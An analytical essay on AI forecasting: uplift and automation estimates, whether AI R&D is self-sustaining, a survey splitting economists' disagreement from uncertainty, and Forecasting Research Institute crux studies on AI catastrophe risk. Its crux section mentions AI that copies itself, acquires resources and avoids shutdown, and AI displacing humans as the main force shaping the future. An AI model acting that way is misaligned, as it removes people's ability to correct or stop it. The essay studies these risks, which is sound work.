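Kwa's example was the AI Futures model's latest date for an Automated Coder, 2049, which comes from assuming that every doubling of the time horizon is equally hard. The model put uplift at the start of 2026 at 1.6. If people do only the tasks that AI can't, AI had automated 1 − 1/1.6 of the work, or 37.5%. Kwa assumed that the figure was at most 20% a year earlier. He argued that such a quick rise doesn't fit a model in which automation is still decades away.

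The odds of automation, meaning the automated share divided by the rest, rose from 0.25 to 0.6 in a year, or 2.4-fold. On the kind of S-shaped curve both models use, the same amount of progress always multiplies the odds by the same factor. Reaching 95% automation, or odds of 19, requires a further 32-fold rise, which would take just under four more years of progress like 2025's. Kwa estimates that the time horizon grew about eightfold in 2025, so it would grow about 3,700-fold in that time. He puts the resulting horizon at 14 years, far less than the 125 years in Lifland's median.

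The calculation is correct, but it changes late dates less than it might seem to. Going from 14 years to 125 takes only about three doublings, and Kwa concludes only that the date should be before 2045 or so instead of 2049. He may have been too cautious, because his 14 years implies a starting horizon of nearly eight hours, whereas Lifland's 125 years is for 80% success, where horizons are shorter. If the 80% horizon was 15 minutes in early 2025 and grew eightfold, it was two hours at the start of 2026, and 95% automation would arrive at a horizon of about four years.

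The bigger problem is that the 1.6 isn't a measurement. It was the AI Futures Project's own guess, and Lifland replied that it should have been 1.8. The result is very sensitive to this number, as the table shows for a starting point of 20% in January 2025:

| Uplift in January 2026 | Share automated | Further years of progress like 2025's until 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.33 | 25% | 14 |
| 1.6 | 37.5% | 3.9 |
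| 1.8 | 44% | 2.7 |
| 2 | 50% | 2.1 |

Kwa's own model allows values from 1.33 to 2, so a long wait is still possible. If automation was below 20% at the start of 2025, every wait in the table is shorter.

The argument also assumes that the curve keeps its shape from 20% to 95%. If the first tasks that AI took over were unusually easy to automate, the rest will take longer. Kwa accepts that the remaining uncertainty lies here. Lifland answered that there is too little evidence about either the level of uplift or its trend. He was more open to the idea that uplift could do slightly better than time horizons, and the two agreed that it plausibly would by the end of 2026.

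The evidence since then supports Lifland on precision. Uplift estimates published in 2026 range from 1.04 to 12, and in Kwa's equation an uplift of 12 would mean AI had already automated 92% of the work. Nobody claims that, so the model can't use staff survey results without adjustment. The evidence on direction favors Kwa, because uplift seems to be rising on every measure that anyone has repeated, which makes very late dates harder to defend.

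### Whether AI progress is self-sustaining yet

Cunningham and colleagues combine several of these drivers to ask whether AI progress has become self-sustaining, by which they mean that it would keep speeding up even if companies added no more people or chips. Their condition is:

r × (rise in research effort per unit of capability) × (rise in capability per unit of software efficiency) > 1

They set r at 1, from the 3-fold estimate of efficiency gains. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and past models suggest a value of 6.5 for the last term. The middle term then has to exceed 1/6.5, or 0.15, so each extra point on the index has to make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had raised its research productivity by 15%.

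To estimate the actual gain per point, they spread the fourfold uplift that Anthropic staff reported in April 2026 over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. The sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09, a gain of 9% per point. They conclude that progress isn't self-sustaining now, but that the feedback seems to be getting stronger and progress could become self-sustaining in the near future.

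The 15% threshold depends entirely on r, though. It falls to 9% if r is 1.6 and to 7% if r is 2.1, the value implied by Ho's best guess. If that guess is right, a 9% gain would be enough.

Their conclusion still holds despite this objection, because 9% is almost certainly too high. They think staff overstated the fourfold uplift, and it applies only to people's work, which is one of several inputs to research. With Kwa's conversion, research became at most 1.5 times as productive, or 2.6% per point. That is below the threshold even if r is 3.7, which would put the threshold at 4%.

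It's harder to rule out that the condition holds now, because 2.6% is an average over more than a year. If the whole gain came in the last eight points, it would be about 5% per point, which is enough to meet the condition if r is 3.7 but not if r is 2.1. The calculation also predates METR's November report on Anthropic.

Cunningham and colleagues give a second way to estimate the middle term, which doesn't rely on self-reports. Under some standard assumptions, the term equals the share of R&D spending that goes to running AI researchers, multiplied by a number they put at 0.15 to 0.3. If r is 1, AI researchers would have to take up at least half of all R&D spending before progress became self-sustaining. If r is 2.5, between 20% and 41% would be enough. No company publishes this share. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the portion of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI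 had grown 100-fold in six months, but it gave no starting level, so the current portion can't be calculated.

Even if the condition is met, the acceleration may be narrow or brief. AI might get rapidly better at improving algorithms, where it can check its own results, without getting much better at other work. Or it might improve only some parts of training. If two parts each use half the compute and AI reduces one part's use to zero, training becomes twice as efficient, and then progress stalls until something improves the other part.

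### What to do when the data can't decide

When the data don't determine a driver's value, a forecaster can report every value that fits. For r, that might be the range from 0.6 to 3.6. Reporting a range is most useful when all of it leads to the same decision or conclusion. In Kwa's forecast, for example, changing the mix of labour and computing power hardly changes the date. When values in the range lead to opposite outcomes, as they do for r, the data don't show which outcome to expect.

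Anyone who needs a single forecast then has to add a prior, and should say so. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* says that guesswork and subjective judgement significantly influence its results. Scher's post also does this well, by giving the method's 16-fold and 60-fold results separately from the author's overall view of 20-fold, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 200-fold.

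Openness about priors matters more here than with ordinary parameters, because evidence won't correct a bad prior. Suppose one forecaster gives the first equation at the start of this section a probability of 80% and another gives it 20%. Both equations predict the same history, so the forecasters should still hold those probabilities after studying every model ever released.

Researchers can choose between rival values by measuring something for which those values predict different results. To distinguish between those two equations, they could train old and new designs at several scales and see whether the new designs' advantage grows. Gundlach and colleagues did this on a small scale, but had to extrapolate their results across five orders of magnitude to reach the size of modern models. Repeating the experiment with larger models would be expensive but informative.

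To estimate the trade-off between labour and computing power, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give research teams random amounts of each, which would break the historical pattern of both growing together. An easier version would vary the amount of AI labour instead of moving staff around. The easiest option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Their answers would be opinions, but managers make this choice regularly as part of their job.

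For uplift, they propose a randomised trial that gives some programmers this year's model and others last year's. The difference between the groups would show how much a given improvement in AI adds, which a comparison with no AI at all can't do. The share of R&D spending that goes on running AI researchers needs no experiment, because the companies could take it from their own accounts.

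## Separating disagreement from uncertainty

A group of forecasters can produce a wide range of predictions because each of them is unsure, or because each is fairly sure of something different. Forecasters who disagree may be able to learn from one another, but if they are all equally unsure, they need new evidence.

Karger and colleagues measured both disagreement and uncertainty in their survey on the economic effects of AI. They concluded that economists disagree mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy, rather than about how fast AI will improve. The data support a narrower version of that claim.

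### The survey

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents eight hours on average. The final sample has 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy (the "AI experts"), 38 superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the American public. Only about 3% of the invited economists and AI experts completed the survey. The researchers also invited Nobel laureates and other well-known economists, but only two of them are in the final sample. The researchers reweighted the economists by experience and continent to match those they had invited.

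Respondents read three descriptions of AI in 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a useful assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student and can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days. Automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells, and robots do the dishes as quickly as people.
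- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It does years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person, but nobody has to be using it yet. Respondents gave each scenario a probability. They then forecast economic growth, labour force participation (the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one) and other outcomes, both overall and for each scenario. The economists' answers were:

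| Scenario | Average probability | Median growth, 2025–29 | Median growth, 2045–49 | Median participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.6% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 59.2% |
| Moderate | 47.4% | 2.6% | 2.8% | 57.0% |
| Rapid | 14.0% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 55.0% |
| Overall | | 2.5% | 2.5% | 58.3% |

The median economist expects growth of only 3.5% a year two decades after the arrival of AI that outperforms people at most tasks. In their written explanations, economists cited shortages of energy and chips, trade wars, an ageing population, and the decades that electricity and personal computers took to raise productivity.

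### Filling in the missing distributions

To separate disagreement from uncertainty, the researchers needed to know how uncertain each respondent was in each scenario. Respondents had given 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for their overall forecast and for the rapid scenario, but only a median for the other two scenarios. The researchers fitted a normal distribution to each set of three percentiles for growth, and a beta distribution to each set for participation, which has to stay between 0% and 100%.

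They then merged the slow and moderate scenarios into one and inferred its distribution from the other answers. With p for a person's probability of rapid progress:

overall mean = p × rapid mean + (1 − p) × slow/moderate mean

The answers supply everything except the slow/moderate mean, so the equation determines it. A similar equation gives the variance.

Some people give forecasts that are mathematically inconsistent. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 30% chance and expects 5% growth in that case, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Their overall forecast is 2.5% growth, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The rapid scenario alone adds 0.3 × (2² + 2.5²), or about 3.1, to the overall variance. But the stated overall variance is only 1, and no forecast for the other scenarios can reduce the total.

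The researchers left these incoherent answers out. The paper's text puts them at 11% to 21% of the economists' distributions, depending on the question, but its appendix table gives about 6% to 16%, including 7% for growth in 2030. Among the general public, the share was as high as 42%.

These exclusions could hide some disagreement about AI progress, because people who think rapid progress is likely are more prone to this kind of inconsistency. The effect on the economists' growth results is probably small. The published variances imply that the economists who remained gave rapid progress an average probability of about 13%, compared with 14% for the full sample.

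### Four parts of the variance

The next step is to pool everyone's distributions into one and divide up its variance. Drawing from the pooled distribution means picking a scenario at random (R), then a forecaster (I), then an outcome (Y) from that forecaster's distribution for that scenario. The chance of picking a scenario is the average probability forecasters give it, and forecasters who think that scenario more likely are more likely to be picked for it.

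The law of total variance says that the variance of any quantity is the average variance within groups plus the variance of the groups' averages. Grouping by scenario gives:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y|R)] + Var(E[Y|R])

Here E[Y|R] is the average outcome in a scenario. Call it M. Applying the same law again, this time grouping by forecaster, splits each half in two:

E[Var(Y|R)] = E[Var(Y|R,I)] + E[Var(E[Y|R,I]|R)]

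Var(M) = E[Var(M|I)] + Var(E[M|I])

The four terms on the right, in order, are the rows of this table, with the economists' results for two of the questions:

| Component | What it measures | Growth, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty within a scenario | How unsure each forecaster would be even if they knew the scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement within a scenario | How far forecasters' expectations for the same scenario differ | 16.1% | 39.7% |
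| Uncertainty between scenarios | How much each forecaster's doubt about the scenario adds | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement between scenarios | How much forecasters' different probabilities for the scenarios add | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Most of the variance in the pooled growth forecast comes from each economist's own uncertainty rather than from disagreement among them. If the economists settled all their disagreements but stayed as unsure as they are now, the standard deviation of the pooled forecast would fall only from 1.49 percentage points to about 1.37. Planners would still face nearly the same range of outcomes.

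Comparing variances makes the disagreement look smaller than it is, because variance is in squared units. Within a scenario, the economists' expectations for 2030 growth have a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points, almost half the 1.3 points for their uncertainty.

For participation in 2050, disagreement within a scenario is much larger, with a standard deviation of about 4.2 percentage points. Among the AI experts, it accounts for 61.7% of the variance, compared with 34% from uncertainty within a scenario. Many of these experts are fairly confident in their forecasts of how many people will be working in 2050, but their forecasts differ.

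### How 6% can hide a fivefold difference

The 0.3% does not mean that forecasters nearly agree about AI progress. In a simple example, one forecaster gives rapid progress a 10% chance and another gives it 50%. Both expect growth of 4% if it happens, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and 2% if it doesn't, with a standard deviation of 1 point. Their average probability of rapid progress is 30%.

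| Component | Calculation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty within a scenario | 0.3 × 2² + 0.7 × 1² | 1.90 | 69% |
| Disagreement within a scenario | Same expectations in each scenario | 0 | 0% |
| Uncertainty between scenarios | 2² × average of 0.1 × 0.9 and 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.68 | 25% |
| Disagreement between scenarios | 2² × variance of 0.1 and 0.5 | 0.16 | 6% |
| Total | | 2.74 | 100% |

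These two people disagree only about AI progress. One thinks rapid progress is five times as likely as the other does, but their disagreement accounts for only 6% of the total variance.

In general:

disagreement between scenarios = (difference in average growth between the scenarios)² × variance of the forecasters' probabilities

The survey's published variances imply that average growth in 2030 is only about one percentage point higher in the rapid scenario than in the merged one. Given that gap, the 0.3% corresponds to a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points in the economists' probabilities, around an average of 13%. An economist one standard deviation above the average gives rapid progress a 21% chance, and one standard deviation below, a 5% chance. This fourfold difference hardly affects the growth forecasts because few of the economists think rapid progress would change growth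 much.

The difference between a 5% and a 21% chance of rapid progress would matter a great deal for some other purposes, such as deciding how urgently to regulate AI, even if growth would be much the same either way.

### What the economists disagree about

Finding the main source of disagreement requires excluding the two uncertainty components. That leaves 16.1% for disagreement within scenarios and 0.3% for disagreement between them, a ratio of about 50 to 1. Karger and colleagues therefore conclude that experts disagree mainly about the economic effects of highly capable AI, and much less about the pace of progress.

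But much of the 16.1% has little to do with highly capable AI. About 10.5 percentage points come from the merged slow/moderate scenario and only 5.6 from the rapid one. Economists who disagree about growth in a world with slow AI progress may be disagreeing about trade or immigration, and some of the 5.6 points must come from such disagreements too. If non-AI disagreement is as large in the rapid scenario as all disagreement is in the slow/moderate one, removing it from the 5.6 points leaves about 4% of the total variance. That is more than ten times the 0.3%, so the conclusion still holds for growth in 2030, but by a smaller margin.

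Merging the slow and moderate scenarios also counts some disagreement about progress as disagreement about economics. The middle half of the economists' probabilities ranged from 17% to 60% for the slow scenario, compared with 7% to 20% for the rapid one. Their median growth forecasts for slow and moderate progress differ by only 0.6 percentage points, so the miscounted disagreement is about 1.5% of the total variance by a rough calculation. Counting it as disagreement about progress instead doesn't change the result.

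The scenarios are also ambiguous. They combine cognitive abilities with robotics, so two people may have different machines in mind when they forecast growth under rapid progress. The rapid scenario also has no upper limit, so one person may picture AI that barely qualifies and another something far more capable. The researchers think this had little effect, because respondents who departed from the descriptions usually did so in the same way, by assuming faster cognitive progress and slower progress in robotics. Ambiguity would have to account for about half of all disagreement within a scenario to reverse the result for 2030, which seems unlikely for a forecast only a few years ahead.

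The 2050 results are less secure because the scenarios describe AI only in 2030. Two economists can agree completely about the scenario and still expect very different AI in 2050, and the method counts that difference as disagreement within a scenario. This may partly explain why within-scenario disagreement about participation rises from 11.6% of the variance in 2030 to 39.7% in 2050. The survey can't show how much of the rise comes from different views of AI progress in the 2030s and 2040s and how much from different views of what AI does to jobs.

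A comparison with another survey supports the researchers' conclusion for 2030. In February 2026 the LEAP panel answered a shorter version of the same questions. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice as high as in the main survey, but the median overall forecast for growth in 2030 was 2.5% in both. The two samples differ in other ways, so this isn't a clean test, but we would expect this result if economists' views of AI progress have little influence on their growth forecasts.

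### Cunningham's view

Cunningham had reached the opposite conclusion after comparing published growth forecasts: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." He thinks forecasters differ mainly about how fast AI's capabilities will improve, and much less about adoption or how well AI can substitute for people.

Both claims could be true if they are about different people. Cunningham compared published studies, some of which forecast growth of 18% or 30% a year. In the survey, the middle half of the economists forecast overall growth of 2% to 3% for 2030. Those economists may disagree with one another for different reasons than Acemoglu's forecast differs from GATE's.

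The survey can partly test this, because it includes people from the AI industry. Among the AI experts, disagreement within a scenario accounts for 14.3% of the variance in growth forecasts for 2030, and disagreement between scenarios accounts for 0.5%. The economists' results are nearly the same, which doesn't help Cunningham's case. A simple division between economists and AI experts therefore can't reconcile the two claims.

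Cunningham's claim also fits only some of the published studies. Cunningham himself notes that Aghion and Bunel changed Acemoglu's inputs because they read the existing evidence differently. Their result was nearly ten times Acemoglu's, and the dispute isn't mainly about how fast AI will improve.

His explanation works better for the gap between those studies and the highest forecasts, in which machines eventually do every task, but it is still incomplete. Acemoglu's formula leaves out the reinvestment and automated research that drive growth in the other models, so economists who choose different models disagree about economics as well as AI.

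### The missing extremes

The most extreme forecasters are probably missing from the survey, as Karger and colleagues acknowledge. The final sample has only 27 people from the AI industry. Even for the rapid scenario in 2050, no group's median came close to 30% growth, although a quarter of the AI experts expected at least 10%. The researchers capped growth at 10% in the pooled distributions so that a few very high forecasts wouldn't dominate the variance.

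Adding people with extreme views wouldn't necessarily favour Cunningham. Suppose an economist with views close to the survey medians for 2050 gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and expects growth of 3.5% if it happens and 2.5% if it doesn't. Suppose a technologist gives it a 60% chance, and expects growth of 20% if it happens and also 2.5% if it doesn't.

| Probability of rapid progress | Growth if it happens | Expected growth |
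|---|---|---|
| Economist's (10%) | Economist's (3.5%) | 2.6% |
| Technologist's (60%) | Economist's (3.5%) | 3.1% |
| Economist's (10%) | Technologist's (20%) | 4.25% |
| Technologist's (60%) | Technologist's (20%) | 13% |

Persuading the economist about AI progress alone raises the economist's expected growth by 0.5 points, compared with 1.65 points for persuading them about the effects alone. Most of the gap closes only if the economist changes both views.

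Each person's expected extra growth is the probability they assign to rapid progress multiplied by the growth they think it would add, so the logarithmic method for comparing growth studies also works here. It attributes 38% of the gap to the difference in probability and 62% to the difference in the effect on growth. Even if the technologist's probability rose to the maximum of 100%, probability would account for only 45%. With someone this optimistic about growth in the sample, disagreement about economics would still account for most of the gap.

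That assumes the economist and the technologist have the same AI in mind, which is harder to believe of them than of two economists in the survey. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most tasks, while Korinek and Suh's 18% growth depends on machines doing all of them. The two might agree completely about economics and still forecast 3.5% and 20% because only the technologist is picturing AI that can do every task. Cunningham would then be right about what divides them.

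### Anchoring on past growth

The survey's interface prominently displayed historical data, and Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have kept their forecasts too close to it. US growth had averaged 2.4% over the previous five years, and every group's median overall forecast for 2030 was 2.4% or 2.5%.

Anchoring could make all the growth forecasts too low without affecting the comparison between the two kinds of disagreement. If it pulls everyone's forecasts halfway towards 2.4%, it halves both the gap in growth between scenarios and the differences between forecasters within each scenario. The variance from each kind of disagreement falls to a quarter, so the ratio stays the same. But if only some respondents anchored, they would disagree with the rest in every scenario, and the method would wrongly count this as disagreement about economics. Showing the historical data to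 a random half of respondents would reveal how much anchoring matters.

A better test of Cunningham's claim would be to ask researchers who have published growth studies the same questions, adding a scenario in which machines can do every task as cheaply and reliably as people. If Acemoglu and the designers of GATE gave similar growth forecasts for that scenario, their dispute would be mainly about whether and when such machines will exist. If their forecasts stayed far apart, the dispute would be about economics.

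## Finding what would change forecasters' minds

Putting the same questions to Acemoglu and GATE's designers would be a small version of a structured exchange, in which forecasters who disagree work together to find out why. In a full exchange, organisers recruit people from both sides and record their forecasts. The participants exchange reasons, often by trying to summarise each other's case, and then look for cruxes, questions whose answers would change a forecaster's overall forecast. For each possible crux, they say how likely the answer is to be yes and what they would forecast if it were. At the end, they revise their forecasts.

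The Forecasting Research Institute ran two such exchanges that covered AI, in 2022 and 2023. Both focused more on the risk of catastrophe than on dates, and their forecasts are now mainly of historical interest. The methods would work just as well for timelines.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that the tournament had 169 participants, of whom 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or catastrophic risk in general. Over four stages, participants worked in teams to improve their forecasts and wrote down their reasons, and the institute gave prizes for good ones.

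The institute couldn't wait until 2100 to pay people for accurate forecasts, so for long-run questions it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. The rationale is that careful forecasters should reach similar answers. But participants who disagree with the consensus do best by reporting the consensus instead of their own view.

Neither side persuaded the other much. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports the final median forecasts that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, which were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Yet the two groups often agreed about the near future. For example, their forecasts of when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad were only five years apart (2030 and 2035). AI systems reached gold-medal scores in 2025.

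The median superforecaster expected advanced AI in 2060 and the median AI expert in 2046. The tests that defined advanced AI were much like those in Metaculus's stronger AGI question, but without the model car task. During the tournament, the standard deviation of the superforecasters' dates fell by 38%, while the AI experts' rose by 35%. Only nine AI experts answered, so one or two people could have caused that rise. Closer agreement among the superforecasters doesn't by itself bring them closer to the AI experts.

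The explanation suggested by one critic, the blogger Scott Alexander, was that many participants had hardly encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months of discussion alongside a dozen other questions probably wasn't enough to absorb them.

### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

The institute's next study tested that explanation by giving fewer people more time on a single subject. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 "sceptics", nine superforecasters and two experts, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. They also recruited 11 "concerned" participants, who were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew about AI. The team expected this group to put the risk of an existential catastrophe, meaning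 extinction or a collapse that lasts at least a million years, above 10%. To find the concerned participants, the team started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study.

The project ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The institute paid participants by the hour, for up to ten hours a week. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned the best into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts, and set aside about an hour each for four questions.

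| Chance of an AI existential catastrophe by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |

The gap between the medians shrank by about five points, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. Six of its members lowered their forecasts and none raised them. But three of the six said their reason was how governments and the public had reacted to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, a reaction they would presumably have noticed without the project. The project had no comparison group of people who followed the news but didn't talk to opponents, so the effect of the discussions is uncertain, though it was probably smaller than five points.

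The effort to expose each group to the other's arguments was also lopsided. Sceptics had to read a series of essays arguing for concern, and most attended question-and-answer sessions with specialists in AI risk. The concerned group had no equivalent programme on the case for scepticism. The study is therefore better evidence that sceptics can resist opposing arguments than that concerned people can.

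### Measuring what a crux is worth

Rosenberg and colleagues use two measures to compare cruxes. The value of information is how much one forecaster expects to learn from the answer. Write U for the larger question and C for the crux. A forecaster's uncertainty about anything with probability p is:

H(p) = −p × log p − (1 − p) × log(1 − p)

This is zero when p is 0% or 100%, and highest at 50%. The value of information is the average fall in uncertainty:

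value of information = H(P(U)) − [P(C) × H(P(U|C)) + P(not C) × H(P(U|not C))]

Dividing it by H(P(U)) gives the share of the forecaster's uncertainty that the crux would remove. A crux scores well if it has a reasonable chance of going either way and would change the forecast a lot, so an almost impossible event scores badly even if it would be shocking.

The value of discrimination is how much the answer would narrow the gap between two forecasters:

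value of discrimination = gap now − [w × gap if C occurs + (1 − w) × gap if it doesn't]

Here w is the probability of the crux. The two forecasters usually disagree about that too, so the institute uses the geometric mean of their odds (the square root of the product of the two odds). A negative result means the answer is expected to drive them further apart.

The institute measures the gap between two forecasts by what each forecaster would gain, on a logarithmic accuracy score, by switching to the other's forecast if the other were right. This equals the difference in probability times the difference in log odds. It gives more weight to differences between very small probabilities than the simplest measure, percentage points, does.

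### A worked example

Suppose A and B disagree about whether an AI milestone will arrive by some date, and find a possible crux.

| | A | B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone, overall | 20% | 70% | 50 points |
| Crux occurs | 30% | 60% | |
| Milestone if the crux occurs | 50% | 80% | 30 points |
| Milestone if it doesn't | 7.1% | 55% | 48 points |

Each person's answers are consistent. For A, 30% of 50% plus 70% of 7.1% is 20%, and for B, 60% of 80% plus 40% of 55% is 70%.

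Resolving the crux would remove 22% of A's uncertainty but only 6% of B's, so A would learn much more from it. A's odds on the crux are 0.43 and B's are 1.5. Their geometric mean is 0.80, which corresponds to a probability of 44.5%. The expected gap is 40 points (44.5% of 30 plus 55.5% of 48). Resolving the crux would close a fifth of the gap on average (18% on the institute's logarithmic scale).

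That average combines two very different outcomes. If the crux occurs, A's forecast rises by 30 points and B's by 10, which brings the forecasts much closer together. If it doesn't, both forecasts fall by similar amounts and the gap barely changes.

If A accepted B's 60% for the crux and changed nothing else, A's forecast for the milestone would rise to 33%, still 37 points below B's, so most of their disagreement is about something else. To find it, they should look at the case in which the crux doesn't occur. B still gives the milestone 55% there, so B must expect it to arrive by some other route. Whether that route exists is a good candidate for the next crux.

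Repeating this step produces a tree of conditional questions. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters in this way and obtained 75 questions about AI risk. The early results favour the method, though they come from a small panel. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of *Conditional Trees* reports that eight superforecasters judged the average question from the interviews that resolves in 2030 to be nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites.

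### Why the best crux closed only 5% of the gap

In the 2023 study, the crux that brought the groups closest together was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI can work out how to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the crux's value with a typical pair of participants, given the aliases Blake and Yael.

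| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, overall | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Crux occurs | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe if the crux occurs | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Catastrophe if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The combined probability of the crux is 22%, so the expected gap is 21.7 points, one point less than now. Rosenberg and colleagues give 21.48 points, a reduction of 5.35%. They appear to have calculated the percentage on the logarithmic scale and then applied it to the gap in points. Calculated directly from the gap in points, the reduction is 4.6%.

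Both figures are small, partly for a mathematical reason. Consistent forecasters can't expect their own forecasts to rise or fall on average, because if they expected a change, they should make it now. So if Blake and Yael gave the crux the same probability, the expected gap would be exactly today's 22.7 points. A crux can narrow the expected gap in points only if the two forecasters disagree about how likely it is.

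Rosenberg and colleagues give an imaginary example of a nearly perfect crux. Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1% and Bob at 40%, but both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and under 1% if it didn't. They disagree only about how likely that growth is, which Alice puts at 1% and Bob at 44%, so learning whether it happened would resolve almost all of their disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that people who disagree a lot probably have no single question like this, because if they did, they would already disagree less.

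Evidence in 2030 could still be important despite a low score. If METR found these abilities, the median sceptic's forecast would rise from 0.1% to 1%. The score is low because the median sceptic gave that finding only a 1% chance. Most of the expected narrowing of the gap between the groups comes from the case where METR doesn't find them, since years of progress without such abilities would make the concerned group somewhat less worried.

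Nobody was asked to forecast what they would think if several of these events happened together, either. The events are probably related, so their separate scores can't be added up. Three or four alarming results in a row might move sceptics much further than any one alone.

The scores are also noisy. Participants answered the METR question twice, with slightly different wording, and the concerned group's median probability was 40% in the ten-minute version and 25% in the one-hour version. Small differences in the ranking of cruxes therefore mean very little, though the METR question was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs if both versions are counted.

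Some popular questions were not useful as cruxes. Whether US growth would average at least 4% a year between 2023 and 2030 made no difference to the median person in either group. Participants thought such growth wasn't very unusual, or had little to do with the risk from AI.

Explosive growth was more informative but didn't narrow the disagreement. The concerned group's median chance of world growth above 15% in some year before 2070 was 43%, and the sceptics' was 2%. But ten participants thought such growth would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four expected no effect. Some saw it as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, others as a sign that people had learned to control AI. Settling the argument between economists about explosive growth would therefore leave much of the argument about risk unresolved.

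### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups were much closer when they considered more kinds of harm over a longer period. At a participant's suggestion, Rosenberg and colleagues asked about extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10, in each case because of AI. The medians for at least one of these were:

| Period | Sceptics | Concerned |
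|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Any time in the thousand years | 30% | 40% |

(The rows don't add up because they are medians of separate answers.)

Both groups also thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically important cognitive work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the concerned group. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics argued that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might choose not to use powerful AI widely.

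Much of the apparent disagreement about whether AI is dangerous was therefore about when it would be dangerous. Broadening the definition of harm also narrowed the relative gap between the groups. Before 2100, the concerned group's median was more than 160 times the sceptics' for existential catastrophe, but less than five times for the broader list of harms. The absolute gap, however, was larger for the broader list, at 27 percentage points instead of 20.

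Nobody knows how to check a forecast for 3023, and many participants stressed that they had little confidence in forecasts this far ahead. The agreement is also of limited use to anyone planning for the next few decades, because the two groups differ most over that period.

### Why the disagreement persisted

Misunderstanding has the least support as an explanation for the disagreement. At the end of the project, each group listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched the arguments the other group gave. A few participants still thought their opponents had misunderstood them, and it's possible to summarise an argument well without fully absorbing it. But sceptics who had spent 80 hours on the project had at least encountered the arguments.

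A theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann narrows down the other possibilities. As *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains, rational people who have the same priors can't keep disagreeing once their forecasts and their rationality are common knowledge. If they still disagree, at least one of those assumptions is false, and the assumption that they have the same priors is especially doubtful.

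Sceptical participants started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that killing everyone would require many things to go wrong. Concerned participants started from what happened to other species, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents, when more intelligent humans arrived. Both observations are true, so neither side could refute the other's, but they lead to very different estimates of what advanced AI will do.

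There is also good evidence of distrust between the groups. Each group's most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics' question was whether the median superforecaster from the tournament would put the risk of extinction at 5% or more, and the concerned group's was whether at least three of five named AI alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the concerned group's question said that such a change wouldn't affect their own forecasts.

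Participants may have assumed that their peers would change their minds only in response to important new evidence. That would be sensible, but each side would still be treating the other's experts as weak evidence. The sceptics also gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps and wanted real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. Their position reflects partly a different prior and partly distrust of the other side's evidence, and the study can't separate the two.

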